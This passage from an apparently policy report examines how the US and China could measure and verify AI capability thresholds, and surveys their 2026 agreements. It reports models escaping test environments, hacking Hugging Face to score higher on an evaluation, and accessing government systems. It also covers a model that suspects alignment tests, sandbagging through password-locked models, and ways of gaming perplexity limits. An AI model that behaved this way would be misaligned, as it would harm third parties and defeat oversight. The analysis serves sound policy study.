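Researchers can estimate how much progress a limit would leave untouched. Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* compared open-weight models from different dates that had the same loss. Their capability scores still rose about half as fast as those of the best open-weight models, with a range of 35 to 75 percent. If closed models behave the same way, a perfectly enforced limit could at most halve the speed of progress. The effect would probably be smaller, because laboratories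 would put more effort into whatever the limit did not cover.

#### Gaming and comparing the scores

To evade a limit on perplexity, a developer has to make its model look worse at prediction than it is. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, imagine a highly capable model that never uses the letter Z. It gives zero probability to any token containing one, so its perplexity is infinite. A subtler method would be to train a model with a loss of 0.70 to give a probability of one in a million to 1 percent of the tokens it should expect. Its loss would rise to 0.83, although it may be almost as useful as before. Larsen and colleagues conclude that auditors would have to read the training code and data, and perhaps retrain the model briefly to bring out abilities the developer had hidden.

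A state that wants to look stronger would instead inflate its score by training its model on the test text. Khrushchev wanted the Soviet missile force to look stronger than it was, and a government hoping to show that it had reached parity would have the same motive.

Even honest scores may not be comparable, because laboratories divide text into tokens differently. Suppose two models each give a short phrase a total probability of 1/8. One splits the phrase into three tokens and has a loss of 0.69 per token, while the other splits it into four and has a loss of 0.52. They predict the phrase equally well, but their losses differ by 0.17, which is more than the difference between GPT-4 and the model that produced the new mathematics. Dividing by the number of characters instead of tokens solves this problem. Differences in test text can also be fixed, and Larsen and colleagues think a third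 party could easily build a shared dataset. For rival states, the text would have to be new to both sides' models, perhaps written after they had finished training.

Anyone can compute the perplexity of an open-weight model if its developer has released the raw pretrained version. Only Anthropic and OpenAI can do this for their own leading models, because the measurement requires the version from before reinforcement learning, which outsiders can't access. For these models, Beijing would have to rely on numbers that American companies choose to publish.

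#### What a sudden drop would mean to a rival

Even if Beijing accepted OpenAI's numbers, its estimate of the time left before a threshold would depend on how fast it expected loss to fall. Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted a trend to the numbers in a METR analysis, *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. They found that loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, seven times as fast. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities at a loss of around 0.68 to 0.70. Starting from 0.76, a laboratory would need about three years to reach that range at the old rate and five to six months at the new one.

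A worst-case planner would assume that AI had begun to speed up its own development. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, suggests a less alarming explanation: OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of accumulated research at once. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that loss had barely moved in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which is consistent with gw's explanation. Mowshowitz also reports a suspicion that the curve's shape is an artefact of measurement, though he doubts it.

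Other measures of capability show no such break. According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), three METR researchers hypothesised on 5 December that this is because models differ in how well they use a longer answer. Since the measures differ, two intelligence agencies could look at accurate data on the same company and disagree about whether it was sprinting.

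### Task time horizons

A time horizon is easier to explain to a politician. METR times skilled people on a range of tasks, most of them in software, and gives AI models the same tasks. Models succeed less often on tasks that take people longer, and a model's time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds half the time. In its capability update of 20 November 2026, METR reported that horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months. Horizons were about an hour in March 2025, and public models now reach up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers.

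At that pace, models would cross a 100-hour threshold in about seven months. If the true horizon could be anywhere from half to twice the measured one, models could cross the threshold up to 3.6 months earlier or later than that. This margin is about half the average lag between American and Chinese models.

The measurements also take more human time as models improve. A 100-hour task takes a person two and a half working weeks. Timing three people on each of 50 such tasks would take 15,000 hours, or about eight years of one person's work, and the threshold might be out of date by the time the results were in. Success half the time on software problems with clear answers is also weak evidence that a model could run a military operation or a research programme, where nobody can quickly check the result.

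A rival can run this kind of test on any model it can use, so it is the easiest of the measures for an outsider to apply. But the tasks have to stay secret, or developers will train their models on them. An agreement between two governments would therefore need an examiner that both governments trusted to write the tasks and keep them secret from both.

### Tests for specific dangerous abilities

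General measures do not show whether a model can help someone make a biological weapon or break into a power grid. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes a more direct test called a threat simulation. Novices attempt safe versions of the main steps of an attack, some with a model's help and some without, and examiners compare how often each group succeeds. The Kimi K3 hacking tests described earlier measure dangerous ability without human volunteers. Some developers specify in advance which abilities would be intolerable without safeguards.

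These tests come closest to measuring what governments fear, and a threshold based on one would have a clear meaning. But their results are noisy. Suppose that 8 of 80 novices succeed without the model and 16 of 80 succeed with it. The success rate has doubled, but chance alone would produce a difference at least that large about 8 percent of the time, so the result would not be statistically significant by the usual standard. A government that wanted to keep using its model could cite the lack of significance even if its rival pointed to the doubling.

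Tests for dangerous capabilities can show that a model is above a threshold more easily than they can show it is below one. A single successful attack proves that the model has the ability, but repeated failure may only mean that the testers wrote poor prompts, gave the model too little time or tested a version with its safeguards on. Revealing the details of a test can also be harmful, since a good test of bioweapons skill lists the steps that matter.

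Some models recognise that they are being tested. UK AISI reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96 percent of cases. These evaluations examine how a model chooses to behave, so if it behaves well because it suspects a test, examiners learn little about how it would behave otherwise. Suspicion matters less for a test of ability, provided the model still tries its best. But OpenAI wants its first limit to depend on whether people can still monitor what models do, which is partly a question about behaviour.

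A state could deceive inspectors more deliberately and pass by giving them a model that hides dangerous knowledge until a user enters a password. *AI Sandbagging* (van der Weij et al., 2024) showed that developers can train such a model. Perplexity has an advantage here because a raw pretrained model only predicts text and is unlikely to alter its score on purpose, although its developers could still alter it.

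### How DeepSeek-R1 caught others by surprise

On 20 January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that matched OpenAI's o1 on several tests of mathematics and coding. A week later Nvidia lost almost $600 billion in market value in a day, and President Trump called the release a "wake-up call" for American industry. Intelligence agencies' expectations are secret, so the evidence that governments were surprised comes mainly from politicians' reactions.

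Most of the relevant information was public. DeepSeek had shown a preview of its reasoning model in November 2024. In December it published V3, the model underlying R1, with a technical report on its training. The company had trained V3 for a little under two months on 2,048 H800s, a version of the H100 that Nvidia had designed to comply with American export rules. Based on the published details, the training took roughly 3 × 10^24 operations, about a thirtieth of the California threshold and a third of the one Anthropic now recommends.

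R1 then improved on V3 through reinforcement learning. On AIME 2024, a set of difficult problems from a school mathematics competition, V3 solved 39 percent and R1 solved 80 percent. Both models were built from the same pretrained base, so the perplexity that Pachocki wants to limit would have been identical. A government tracking only compute or loss would have missed the improvement, although testing the models on the competition problems would have revealed it immediately.

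The surprise came partly from misjudging costs. Amodei argued at the time that V3 was about as good as American models seven to ten months older, and that its low price was roughly in line with falling costs. R1 supports Arnold's argument that watching chips is not enough, but it also shows that governments can overlook progress that a rival has openly described. A shared threshold would have helped in 2025 only if someone had been responsible for measuring new models against it.

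### What a rival could verify without learning secrets

Once states have chosen how to measure AI capability, they still have to convince each other that the results are accurate, and they face the same conflict between transparency and security as in the Cold War. Four methods could help.

| Method | What it could prove | To whom | What leaks | How ready it is |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip and data-centre monitoring | How much computing a known site can do | Any state with satellites, or joint inspectors | Locations and total capacity | Satellites work now, but inspecting chips needs an agreement |
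| Hardware-enabled guarantees | That certain chips obeyed an agreed rule | Any state that trusts the device | Little, if the design is sound | Research designs |
| Third-party audits | That a company's records support its claims | Mainly its home government and the public | Whatever the auditors see and pass on | In limited use |
| Embedded evaluators | What a laboratory's unreleased models can do | Readers of the published findings | Hints about unreleased models and the pace of research | In use at American companies since late 2026 |

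Satellites can find large data centres, and inspectors could count the chips inside. Yonadav Shavit's *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) sets out a way to check what the chips were used for. Each chip would occasionally store a short fingerprint of the model it was training. Inspectors would examine a random sample of chips, and the owner would have to produce training records that account for every fingerprint. The inspectors could rerun part of the training to confirm that the records were genuine.

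Inspectors can detect a forbidden training run by checking a small random sample of a state's declared chips. If a state has declared a million chips and is using 10,000 of them for a forbidden run, inspectors who check 300 have a 95 percent chance of finding at least one of the 10,000. For a run on 3,000 chips, they would need to check about 1,000 to have the same chance. But the checks involve training records, which contain a laboratory's most valuable secrets, so they would have to take place on machines that could not send data back to the inspectors' own state. Sampling would also miss a run on undeclared chips.

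The study of flexible hardware-enabled guarantees cited at the start considers devices that would build the check into the chip. In designs of this kind, a secure processor beside each AI chip monitors what passes in and out, enforces the agreed rule and signs a report. A protective case disables the chip if someone opens it. Ideally, Beijing would learn only that no run on a set of American chips had exceeded 10^25 operations.

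The device is hard to secure because it must withstand tampering by its owner, who keeps the chip in a private building and has the resources of a state. Existing protections were not designed for such an owner. In October 2025, researchers described TEE.fail, an attack that uses less than $1,000 of equipment to extract secret keys from protected areas of recent Intel and AMD processors. They also used the keys to defeat a similar protection on Nvidia's AI chips.

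Both sides also have to accept the device. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged backdoors in its H20 chip, after American lawmakers proposed that exported chips report their location. Nvidia denied that the chip had any. China would probably want to examine the design of a guarantee processor, and perhaps help manufacture it. The system would not cover chips already in use unless engineers could fit them with a similar device.

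**Third-party audits.** Auditors can examine things that satellites and chips don't record, such as internal test results, security, and whether a company followed its own rules. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage and colleagues, 2026) proposes four levels of assurance, from time-limited audits of particular systems to continuous verification intended to withstand deception. Rival states would need a level near the top of that scale, because a government can order a company to lie. Most current audits rely on the company's cooperation.

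The American government is encouraging audits of AI companies, and Reuters reported in December 2026 that six of them, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, had agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of the month. The simulation games showed that Washington has a poor view of its own laboratories, which these audits may improve. The audits do little for Beijing, because auditors who answer to American companies and officials have no duty to reassure China.

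**Embedded evaluators.** In October 2026 Anthropic gave six METR staff access similar to that of its own employees, and compared them to the examiners that regulators station inside banks. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. In November OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. The four organisations can publish independently, though OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for delays.

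Early results suggest that inside access changes what outsiders believe. METR published an assessment of AI's role in Anthropic's research on 5 November. In *Updates from METR report*, Tom Davidson (2026) concluded that AI was already speeding up AI research much more than he had thought, that full automation was closer, and that an intelligence explosion was more likely. An honest evaluator's findings may be alarming, and a rival government could have read the same report.

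METR left the names off some models in a chart of Anthropic's capability scores, but dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, used the dates to guess that two of them were other versions of public models and that a third was a Mythos model. dprkay estimated the gap between versions at about three weeks of progress. An intelligence agency could presumably make better guesses.

The evaluators would have to include people whom both rival governments trusted. In one arrangement, American and Chinese examiners would each take sealed tests to a laboratory in the other country, run them on a model in a room there, and leave with only the score. They would still have to establish that the model they tested was the laboratory's best.

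### Unreleased models

Released models can give a rival a badly outdated picture of a laboratory's capabilities. Anthropic's loss curve ends with three unreleased models, from August, September and November 2026. The November model scored well above Fable 5.2, the company's best public model, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). Outsiders know this because Anthropic chose to publish the curve. If public models have a time horizon of 27 hours and a laboratory is three months ahead of them, METR's doubling rate would put the laboratory's best unreleased model at about 48 hours.

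To show that a rival is below a threshold, inspectors need evidence about every place where a more powerful model could be. Suppose Washington thinks there is a 20 percent chance that China has a secret project above the threshold, and that such a project is equally likely to be at a declared site or a hidden one. Suppose also that inspectors would certainly find a project at a declared site. If they find nothing, the chance falls to 11 percent. Repeating the inspection does not lower it further, because the first inspection already ruled out the declared sites and the project could still be at a hidden one.

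That may be enough. In the example based on Fearon's model, the declining state would attack if it put the chance of a sudden shift above about 15 percent, so a clean report that lowered its estimate from 20 to 11 percent would prevent a war. A clean report is much less reassuring to a government that already suspects a hidden site. If Washington put the chance of a hidden site at 20 percent and thought the declared sites were probably clean, inspecting the declared sites would hardly change its mind.

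Reinforcement learning makes the search harder. In pretraining, thousands of chips have to exchange data constantly, which favours a few large sites. In reinforcement learning, copies of a model do much of the work by attempting tasks separately, so a state could spread that work over many smaller sites. It could also start with a model that inspectors had already found to be below the threshold. As R1 showed, the starting model's abilities may be a poor guide to how capable the finished model will be.

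Finding hidden chips therefore matters more than the precision of any test. Production and sales records would help, because few companies can make the most advanced chips and inspectors could compare the number sold with the number declared. But if a country had bought a million chips and could account for 98 percent of them, the missing 20,000 could carry out 10^26 operations in under five months, and 10^25 in about two weeks.

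## What the United States and China have agreed since May 2026

Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met three times between May and November 2026. Their governments now have a standing dialogue on AI and have agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents. They have not announced a capability threshold, a limit on what either side may build, or any way to check each other's systems.

### From Beijing to Washington

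Trump's visit to Beijing from 13 to 15 May, the first by an American president in nine years, made new talks on AI possible but produced little in writing. *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid, About U.S.-China Tech Competition*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, lists AI among the subjects the leaders touched on, but neither government's account of the meeting explicitly mentioned technology. The two sides were also deeply suspicious of each other. According to Axios' *Trump aims to defy gravity with Beijing friendship summit* (2026), a memo by Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, had accused Chinese entities of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal frontier AI from American companies.

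The talks began in September, when Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met Vice Premier He Lifeng in New York shortly before Xi's state visit to Washington. Bessent proposed that the two governments notify each other of AI incidents that affect national security, according to Roytburg (2026), in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reported that China's commerce ministry described the meeting as the first AI dialogue under the two countries' economic and trade consultation mechanism. American and Chinese officials had already discussed AI risks in Geneva in May 2024. The new talks began as part of tariff negotiations led by the two countries' trade negotiators.

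In public, Trump was dismissive, telling the UN General Assembly that week that the United States rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI. On 24 September he wrote that he wanted to leave the technology "exactly where it is" and that China wanted the same. A few hours later, Xi stood next to him and said the two countries had a responsibility to keep AI under human control.

The summit produced the dialogue and the incident channel anyway. *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, lists AI seventh of eight items. The ministry also said that the two countries' militaries would conclude a memorandum on crisis communication and prevention "as soon as possible".

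### Two official versions of one agreement

The American version appears in a White House fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026). *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the fact sheet's passage on AI and the one from China's State Council, which matches the foreign ministry's text.

| | American wording | Chinese wording |
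|---|---|---|
| Name of the forum | "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" |
| Subject | "risks and benefits related to SI" | "risks and benefits related to AI" |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Channel | for "SI incidents" | for "AI incidents" |

The two governments' accounts agree in substance but use different names for the technology. The Trump administration calls AI in general "super intelligence". The White House said that both leaders had agreed to use this term, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). But the Chinese government wrote "AI" throughout, as did the state news agency Xinhua in *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026).

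Using "superintelligence" this loosely does no harm while the two sides are only talking, but it would cause trouble in an agreement about a threshold, because strategists use the word for the level of AI they worry about most. If the US government already applies it to a customer-service chatbot, the two governments will need another word for the point at which a system could let one of them dominate the other.

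### The November meeting in Shenzhen

In a speech in New York on 10 November, Bessent set out what the United States wanted from the dialogue. According to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026), he expected the two sides to exchange practices for testing advanced models before release and for "keeping human judgment firmly in command". He also warned that their interests would not always coincide. *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) notes that the dialogue came with no commitment to slow AI development.

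The incident channel was apparently still unfinished. 凤凰网, a Hong Kong-linked Chinese news site, reported in *贝森特：美方将在深圳APEC会议期间同中方重点磋商“超级智能”* (2026) that Bessent hoped to build the channel with China and planned to make AI a focus of the talks in Shenzhen. On 17 November, the day before the Asia-Pacific summit opened in Shenzhen, the governments had still not announced a separate date for the AI exchange, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

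Trump and Xi met on 19 November. According to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), the official Chinese account, Xi called for closer coordination against AI's safety risks. The account does not mention a session of the AI dialogue or progress on the channel. Trump said at the summit that the United States opposed global AI regulation, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

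It is therefore unclear whether the promised exchange took place. By early December, neither government seems to have announced a separate session or published results from one. They may count the Shenzhen meeting as the exchange, since Bessent said beforehand that it would advance the dialogue.

The main AI result from Shenzhen is a statement about military decisions, and the public account of it comes from Bessent. On 20 November he told CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always be involved in "any military decisions" made with AI. He then said that AI should not be autonomous "for major military actions", as AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reported. These commitments differ, because an air-defence system that shot down a single drone without human involvement would break the first but probably not the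 second.

Xinhua reported Xi's general point about human control, but no agreement on military AI. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, observed that neither side had explained how the arrangement would work. In November 2024, President Biden and Xi agreed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. The new statement covers much more than that, if China reads it as Bessent does.

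Neither state could easily tell whether the other was keeping to the agreement. A missile launched by software looks the same from outside as one launched by an officer. An officer's "involvement" might also mean anything from studying the evidence for ten minutes to approving the computer's recommendation in two seconds.

### What the agreements leave out

| Step | Reveals capability? | Defines a threshold? | Limits anything? | Allows checking? |
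|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beijing summit, May | No | No | No | No |
| AI dialogue, September | No, though the US wants to exchange testing methods | No | No | No |
| Incident channel, September | Only what a state chooses to report | No | No | No |
| Military crisis memorandum, planned | No | No | No | No |
| Military AI statement, November | No | No | The use of AI in military decisions, by the American account | No |

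The two governments have agreed only on confidence-building measures and a broad promise about how to use AI in war. Unless spies have supplied the information, planners in either capital who prepare for the worst case know no more about the rival's unreleased models than they did before the May summit.

By Kydd's test, joining the dialogue is also weak evidence that a state prefers joint restraint to winning, because a government that planned to race in secret could attend every session without slowing its laboratories.

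### When a warning is worth sending

The incident channel addresses the narrower problem of one state mistaking the other's accident for an attack. Commentators have compared it to the Cold War hotline, but the governments have published few details. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted in September that nobody had said which incidents would qualify or what each side would report. Seven weeks later, EconoTimes found the same gaps and no public information about who would staff the channel or what should happen after an alert. It cited Christopher LaRoche, who argued in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that without shared criteria a technical fault could look like an attack.

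A simple calculation shows both the use and the danger of such a channel. Suppose Chinese security staff find an American AI agent inside a government network and think an accident and an attack are equally likely. They expect Washington to warn them after 90 percent of accidents, and to falsely report 30 percent of attacks as accidents. A warning then lowers their estimated chance of an attack from 50 to 25 percent, but silence raises it to 88 percent, because they would have expected to hear about an accident.

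Silence after an incident is more alarming once a channel exists, but Washington can report only the incidents it knows about. In June 2026 an OpenAI model entered non-public parts of an Australian government service for Medicare statistics during an internal training and evaluation exercise. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that Australia's government did not hear of it until September. In the example, if Washington learned of only half of all accidents in time, it would send warnings after 45 percent of them. A warning would then lower Beijing's estimate of the chance of an attack only to 40 percent, and silence would raise it to 56 percent. Beijing would therefore learn little from either, if it knew how poorly informed Washington was. If it assumed that Washington heard about every accident, it would read far too much into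 silence.

The channel would therefore work better if each government first required its companies to report incidents quickly. The two sides would also need to agree on what to report. A rule based on effects, such as one that covers any unauthorised entry by an AI agent into a foreign government's network, would be easier to apply in a hurry than one based on how "serious" an incident was.

An alert might also reveal a government's capabilities to its rival, for example that it has an AI model able to break out of a secure test environment. The government with the most advanced systems would then have the most reason to stay silent, as in Ding's model of safety warnings.

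### Proposals for a shared threshold

The Strategic Foresight Group, a think tank in Mumbai, has proposed that the United States and China share a threshold based on computing power and tied to four catastrophic risks. Such a threshold would be easy to write into an agreement, but computing power alone is a poor guide to danger, as DeepSeek's R1 showed.

Tying the threshold to particular risks could partly solve this problem if compute determined which models the states had to test, and the tests determined which models needed safeguards. The compute threshold could then be set quite low, because crossing it would lead only to a test. The tests would have to be accurate, though, because four tests produce more false alarms than one. If each test wrongly flagged 5 percent of harmless models, and the errors were independent, about 19 percent of harmless models would fail at least one.

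The Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, an American think tank, suggests that the two countries take the more modest step of exchanging testing methods. Bessent's November speech contained much the same idea. Without common methods, two governments could agree on a threshold and then disagree about whether a model had crossed it. However, knowing how a rival tests its models does not show how those models score.

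The exchange could begin with American and Chinese testers each examining the same public, open-weight model and comparing their results. They could discuss V4 Pro, on which DeepSeek and CAISI, the American government's testing centre, disagreed. Finding out why the scores differed would be progress towards a shared measure and would not expose either country's secret systems. Tests for bioweapons skills would be harder to share safely.

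Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, similarly thinks cooperation might start with limited exchanges of non-sensitive technical information, according to EconoTimes. He warned that distrust could hinder even these exchanges.

Anthropic's Dario Amodei went further at the UN Security Council in September. Roytburg reports that he proposed starting with bans every country could accept, such as one on using AI to make biological weapons. Governments would then build systems to verify each other's commitments, and later a global alert system. The United States and China have started with alerts, probably because alerts are the easiest part. They rely entirely on the sender's word, while verification would require each government to let the other examine something it would rather hide.

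The Asia Society, an American organisation that works on relations with Asia, identifies a practical obstacle to all of these proposals: the people with the expertise to evaluate AI models are not the people with the authority to negotiate. This was true of the first round of talks. Bessent and He could commit their governments to a tariff reduction, but neither could judge whether a test of hacking ability was sound. CAISI's staff could, but they had no authority to promise China anything. A technical working group that reported to the two negotiators would be one way to bring these people together.

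### How China describes the competition

Chinese official writing mostly presents AI as a field of economic competition that American restrictions have distorted. *共促全球人工智能健康有序发展* (2026), a commentary published in the state-run China Economic Net a week after the Washington summit, argues that healthy competition keeps both countries innovative and that technological and trade barriers raise costs for everyone. It urges both sides to give up zero-sum thinking.

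The commentary supports part of the case for visibility. It predicts that the dialogue will reduce misjudgements through shared experience and joint analysis, and it calls for a "transparent and predictable" environment. But this transparency concerns research exchanges and business between the two countries. The commentary proposes better systems for assessing risk, but does not suggest that either state reveal what its best models can do.

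Scholars in China have been cautiously positive. Fudan University (2026), in Shanghai, wrote after the May summit that the meeting had helped make dialogue on AI more pragmatic and that long-term prospects for cooperation were promising. According to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026), Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization in Beijing saw the working-level contacts and crisis mechanisms agreed in September as an attempt to make stability depend less on the two leaders' personal relationship. In November, China's ambassador in Washington, Xie Feng, called on the two countries to focus mainly on cooperation and manage their differences.

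These statements are poor evidence of what Chinese leaders privately believe. Officials and state media have reason to present China as the cooperative party, and Chen Yixin, the state security minister, described American models as a threat in the same month as the Washington summit. China is also gathering support from other countries. In July it launched the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization with 29 countries, none of them a major Western democracy. Pakistan, a founding member, told the Security Council that safety measures must not become "instruments of denial of technology".

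Each side has also suspected that calls for a slowdown are a trick by the other. Trump dismissed fears of an AI catastrophe as a "sick conspiracy" to help China win. Chinese leaders and state-backed media called Amodei's warnings fearmongering meant to protect America's lead, according to *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*. A proposed threshold would meet the same suspicion, whichever of the two countries suggested it. A US-proposed ceiling just above the best American model would stop the United States from advancing much further, but Chinese officials could see it as a way to keep China from ever overtaking. A proposal from a third country, such as the Strategic Foresight Group's, may have a slightly better chance of a fair hearing.

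### The case that talks will yield little

Most of the analysts in ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026) thought substantial cooperation unlikely soon, because both countries see AI as central to their economic and military competition. Sarah Kreps, director of Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute, said that both want to avoid a catastrophe but have also said AI is valuable for global competition, which makes it "very difficult to take aggressive action together".

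Bessent's remarks support the sceptics. When he announced the military statement in an interview, he said American laboratories had to keep their lead because it was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models. He insisted that the statement had nothing to do with that competition. He is probably right, and this may be why the two sides could agree on it. A threshold that required the leader to stop, or even to show how far ahead it was, would affect the competition directly.

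The dialogue's connection to trade is another weakness. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) reports analysts' concern that an unfinished tariff deal and new American limits on chip sales could strain relations again. If the trade talks collapsed, the AI dialogue might stop just when the two governments most needed it. China suspended nuclear arms control talks in July 2024 over American arms sales to Taiwan, so a dispute unrelated to AI could be enough to halt the AI dialogue.

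The Cold War rivals also began modestly, with the hotline, and agreed on their first missile limits nine years later. That precedent is only partly encouraging, because those limits relied on satellites, which have no equivalent for AI models. Nine years is also more than fifteen times the average lag between the best American and Chinese models.

Trump and Xi expect to meet for a fourth time at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December. A date for the next AI exchange, a list of reportable incidents or a Chinese version of the military statement would each be modest progress. A joint test of a public model would be the first step towards measuring a threshold.

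## Decisions on which racing and regulation conflict

The talks between Washington and Beijing have not limited what either side may build, so laboratories and governments still decide for themselves how careful to be. Racing and regulation often conflict on these decisions. Suppose an American laboratory finishes a model 60 days before its Chinese rival finishes an equally good one, then tests it for 45 days. The American lead shrinks to 15 days if the rival releases its model untested, but stays at 60 if the rival also tests for 45 days. The laboratory loses some of its lead only if it tests for longer than its rival.

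The table compares what a state would want if it cared only about winning with what a regulator would want if it cared only about the danger both states share. Most governments have both aims.

| Decision | A racing state wants | A regulator wants | They agree when |
|---|---|---|---|
| How long to test | Just enough to make the model reliable | Enough to find out what harm it could do | A failure would mostly hurt the state itself |
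| Whether to pause | No pause, unless the rival also stops | A pause whenever safeguards fail | The developer is losing control of its own system |
| What to disclose | Secrecy about methods and weaknesses | Prompt reports of dangers and accidents | Others need the report to protect the state's own networks |
| How tightly to guard models | Strong protection against theft | Protection against theft and escape, with access for inspectors | Criminals or terrorists could misuse a stolen model |
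| Whether to sell chips abroad | To keep the best chips from its rival | Chips only where someone can monitor their use | The buyer would hide the chips from inspectors |

### Testing and pausing

OpenAI's most serious accident of 2026 happened during an internal test. In July, models broke out of a controlled test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and four other services, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reported that the models were trying to score higher on a cybersecurity evaluation. A rule that only required more testing before release would not have helped, because the accident happened during a test. A regulator would therefore want checks before a laboratory runs a powerful model, even internally. A racing state would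 give up more by accepting these checks than by accepting rules on release, because laboratories use new models to speed up their own research well before releasing them.

Anthropic's *2028* (2026), an essay on competition with China, argues that a neck-and-neck race would push companies in both countries to release models without prudent testing and make governments reluctant to regulate. It cites the fact that only 3 of 13 leading Chinese laboratories had published any safety evaluation results as of 2025. It also cites a CAISI test in which a version of DeepSeek's R1 complied with 94 percent of overtly malicious requests under a common method of evading safeguards, compared with 8 percent for American models. These figures show that Chinese laboratories took less care, but not that a close race was the reason, since American laboratories also race closely with one another and took more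 care by the same figures.

OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks after the July accident, and its largest planned reinforcement learning runs were still on hold in August. On 20 September, an internal research model escaped from a restricted training environment through a gap in the filter that controls which internet addresses the model can look up, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026). Kahn (2026) reported in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* that the security upgrades OpenAI had made since July were not enough.

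Three days later, Sam Altman told the UN Security Council that competition did not excuse recklessness. He said OpenAI had slowed down on its own before and would do so again (Stanciuc, 2026, *Sam Altman tells UN Security Council OpenAI will slow down*). That same week, OpenAI paused training of its latest models. It said it would resume only when it was confident that it had additional safeguards, and that it expected to have to pause again (Condon, 2026, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*).

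In November OpenAI wrote that the September pause had come "at a real competitive cost", according to Constantin. The company had reason to stress this, since it was arguing for rules that would also slow its rivals. But the claim is plausible, because the leading American laboratories are close enough for a few weeks to matter. China is much further behind, by seven months on average, so the two-week pause in July was equal to about 7 percent of the American lead. If every American laboratory had stopped together, none would have fallen behind the others and the country would have kept most of its lead. Six such pauses a year would use up the lead in about two and a half years if China continued at full speed. It would probably take longer because, as in Gan's model, a follower has less to copy as it catches up.

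President Trump drew the opposite conclusion. He told reporters that week that the United States would not be "putting on brakes" and that critics wanted to stop its progress "because we're leading China by a lot". He offered the lead as a reason not to pause, although a large lead makes pausing less risky.

A unilateral pause also leaves everyone else free to continue. Anthony Aguirre, who runs the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, said staying in charge would take "more than a unilateral temporary pause", according to Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026). Some OpenAI researchers agree. Several signed a July petition called "Pacing the Frontier", and one, Leo Gao, wrote that laboratories must coordinate to slow down.

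The White House accord of 29 September coordinates the companies, but on measures that take them little time. Mascellino (2026) reported in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX made voluntary commitments on internal controls, audits and board oversight. They have until 31 December to hire outside auditors. Stan (2026) reported in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that standards for internal controls and reviews by company boards are due in January. The auditors may therefore start work before the standards exist.

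All six companies take on the same duties at about the same time, so none falls behind the others by complying. But a company can hire an auditor without slowing down. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Trump backed a rapid expansion of data centres at the same event, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026).

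### Disclosure and security

On 25 September, hours before it announced the pause, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had behaved unexpectedly on federal websites over the summer. Condon reports that the agents had found developer keys for Department of Education data and had reposted public information from the Securities and Exchange Commission elsewhere online. The disclosure showed rivals how weak OpenAI's controls were and gave politicians a reason to regulate it, so a company that cared only about winning would have kept quiet. But the agencies needed the warning to check their systems for damage, and even a government bent on racing would want to know about a breach of its own networks.

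Voluntary disclosure also depends on what the company notices and chooses to report. Transluce, one of the evaluators OpenAI later invited in, said agents apparently from OpenAI had tried and failed to hack a Department of Education website. OpenAI had not confirmed this when it announced the pause.

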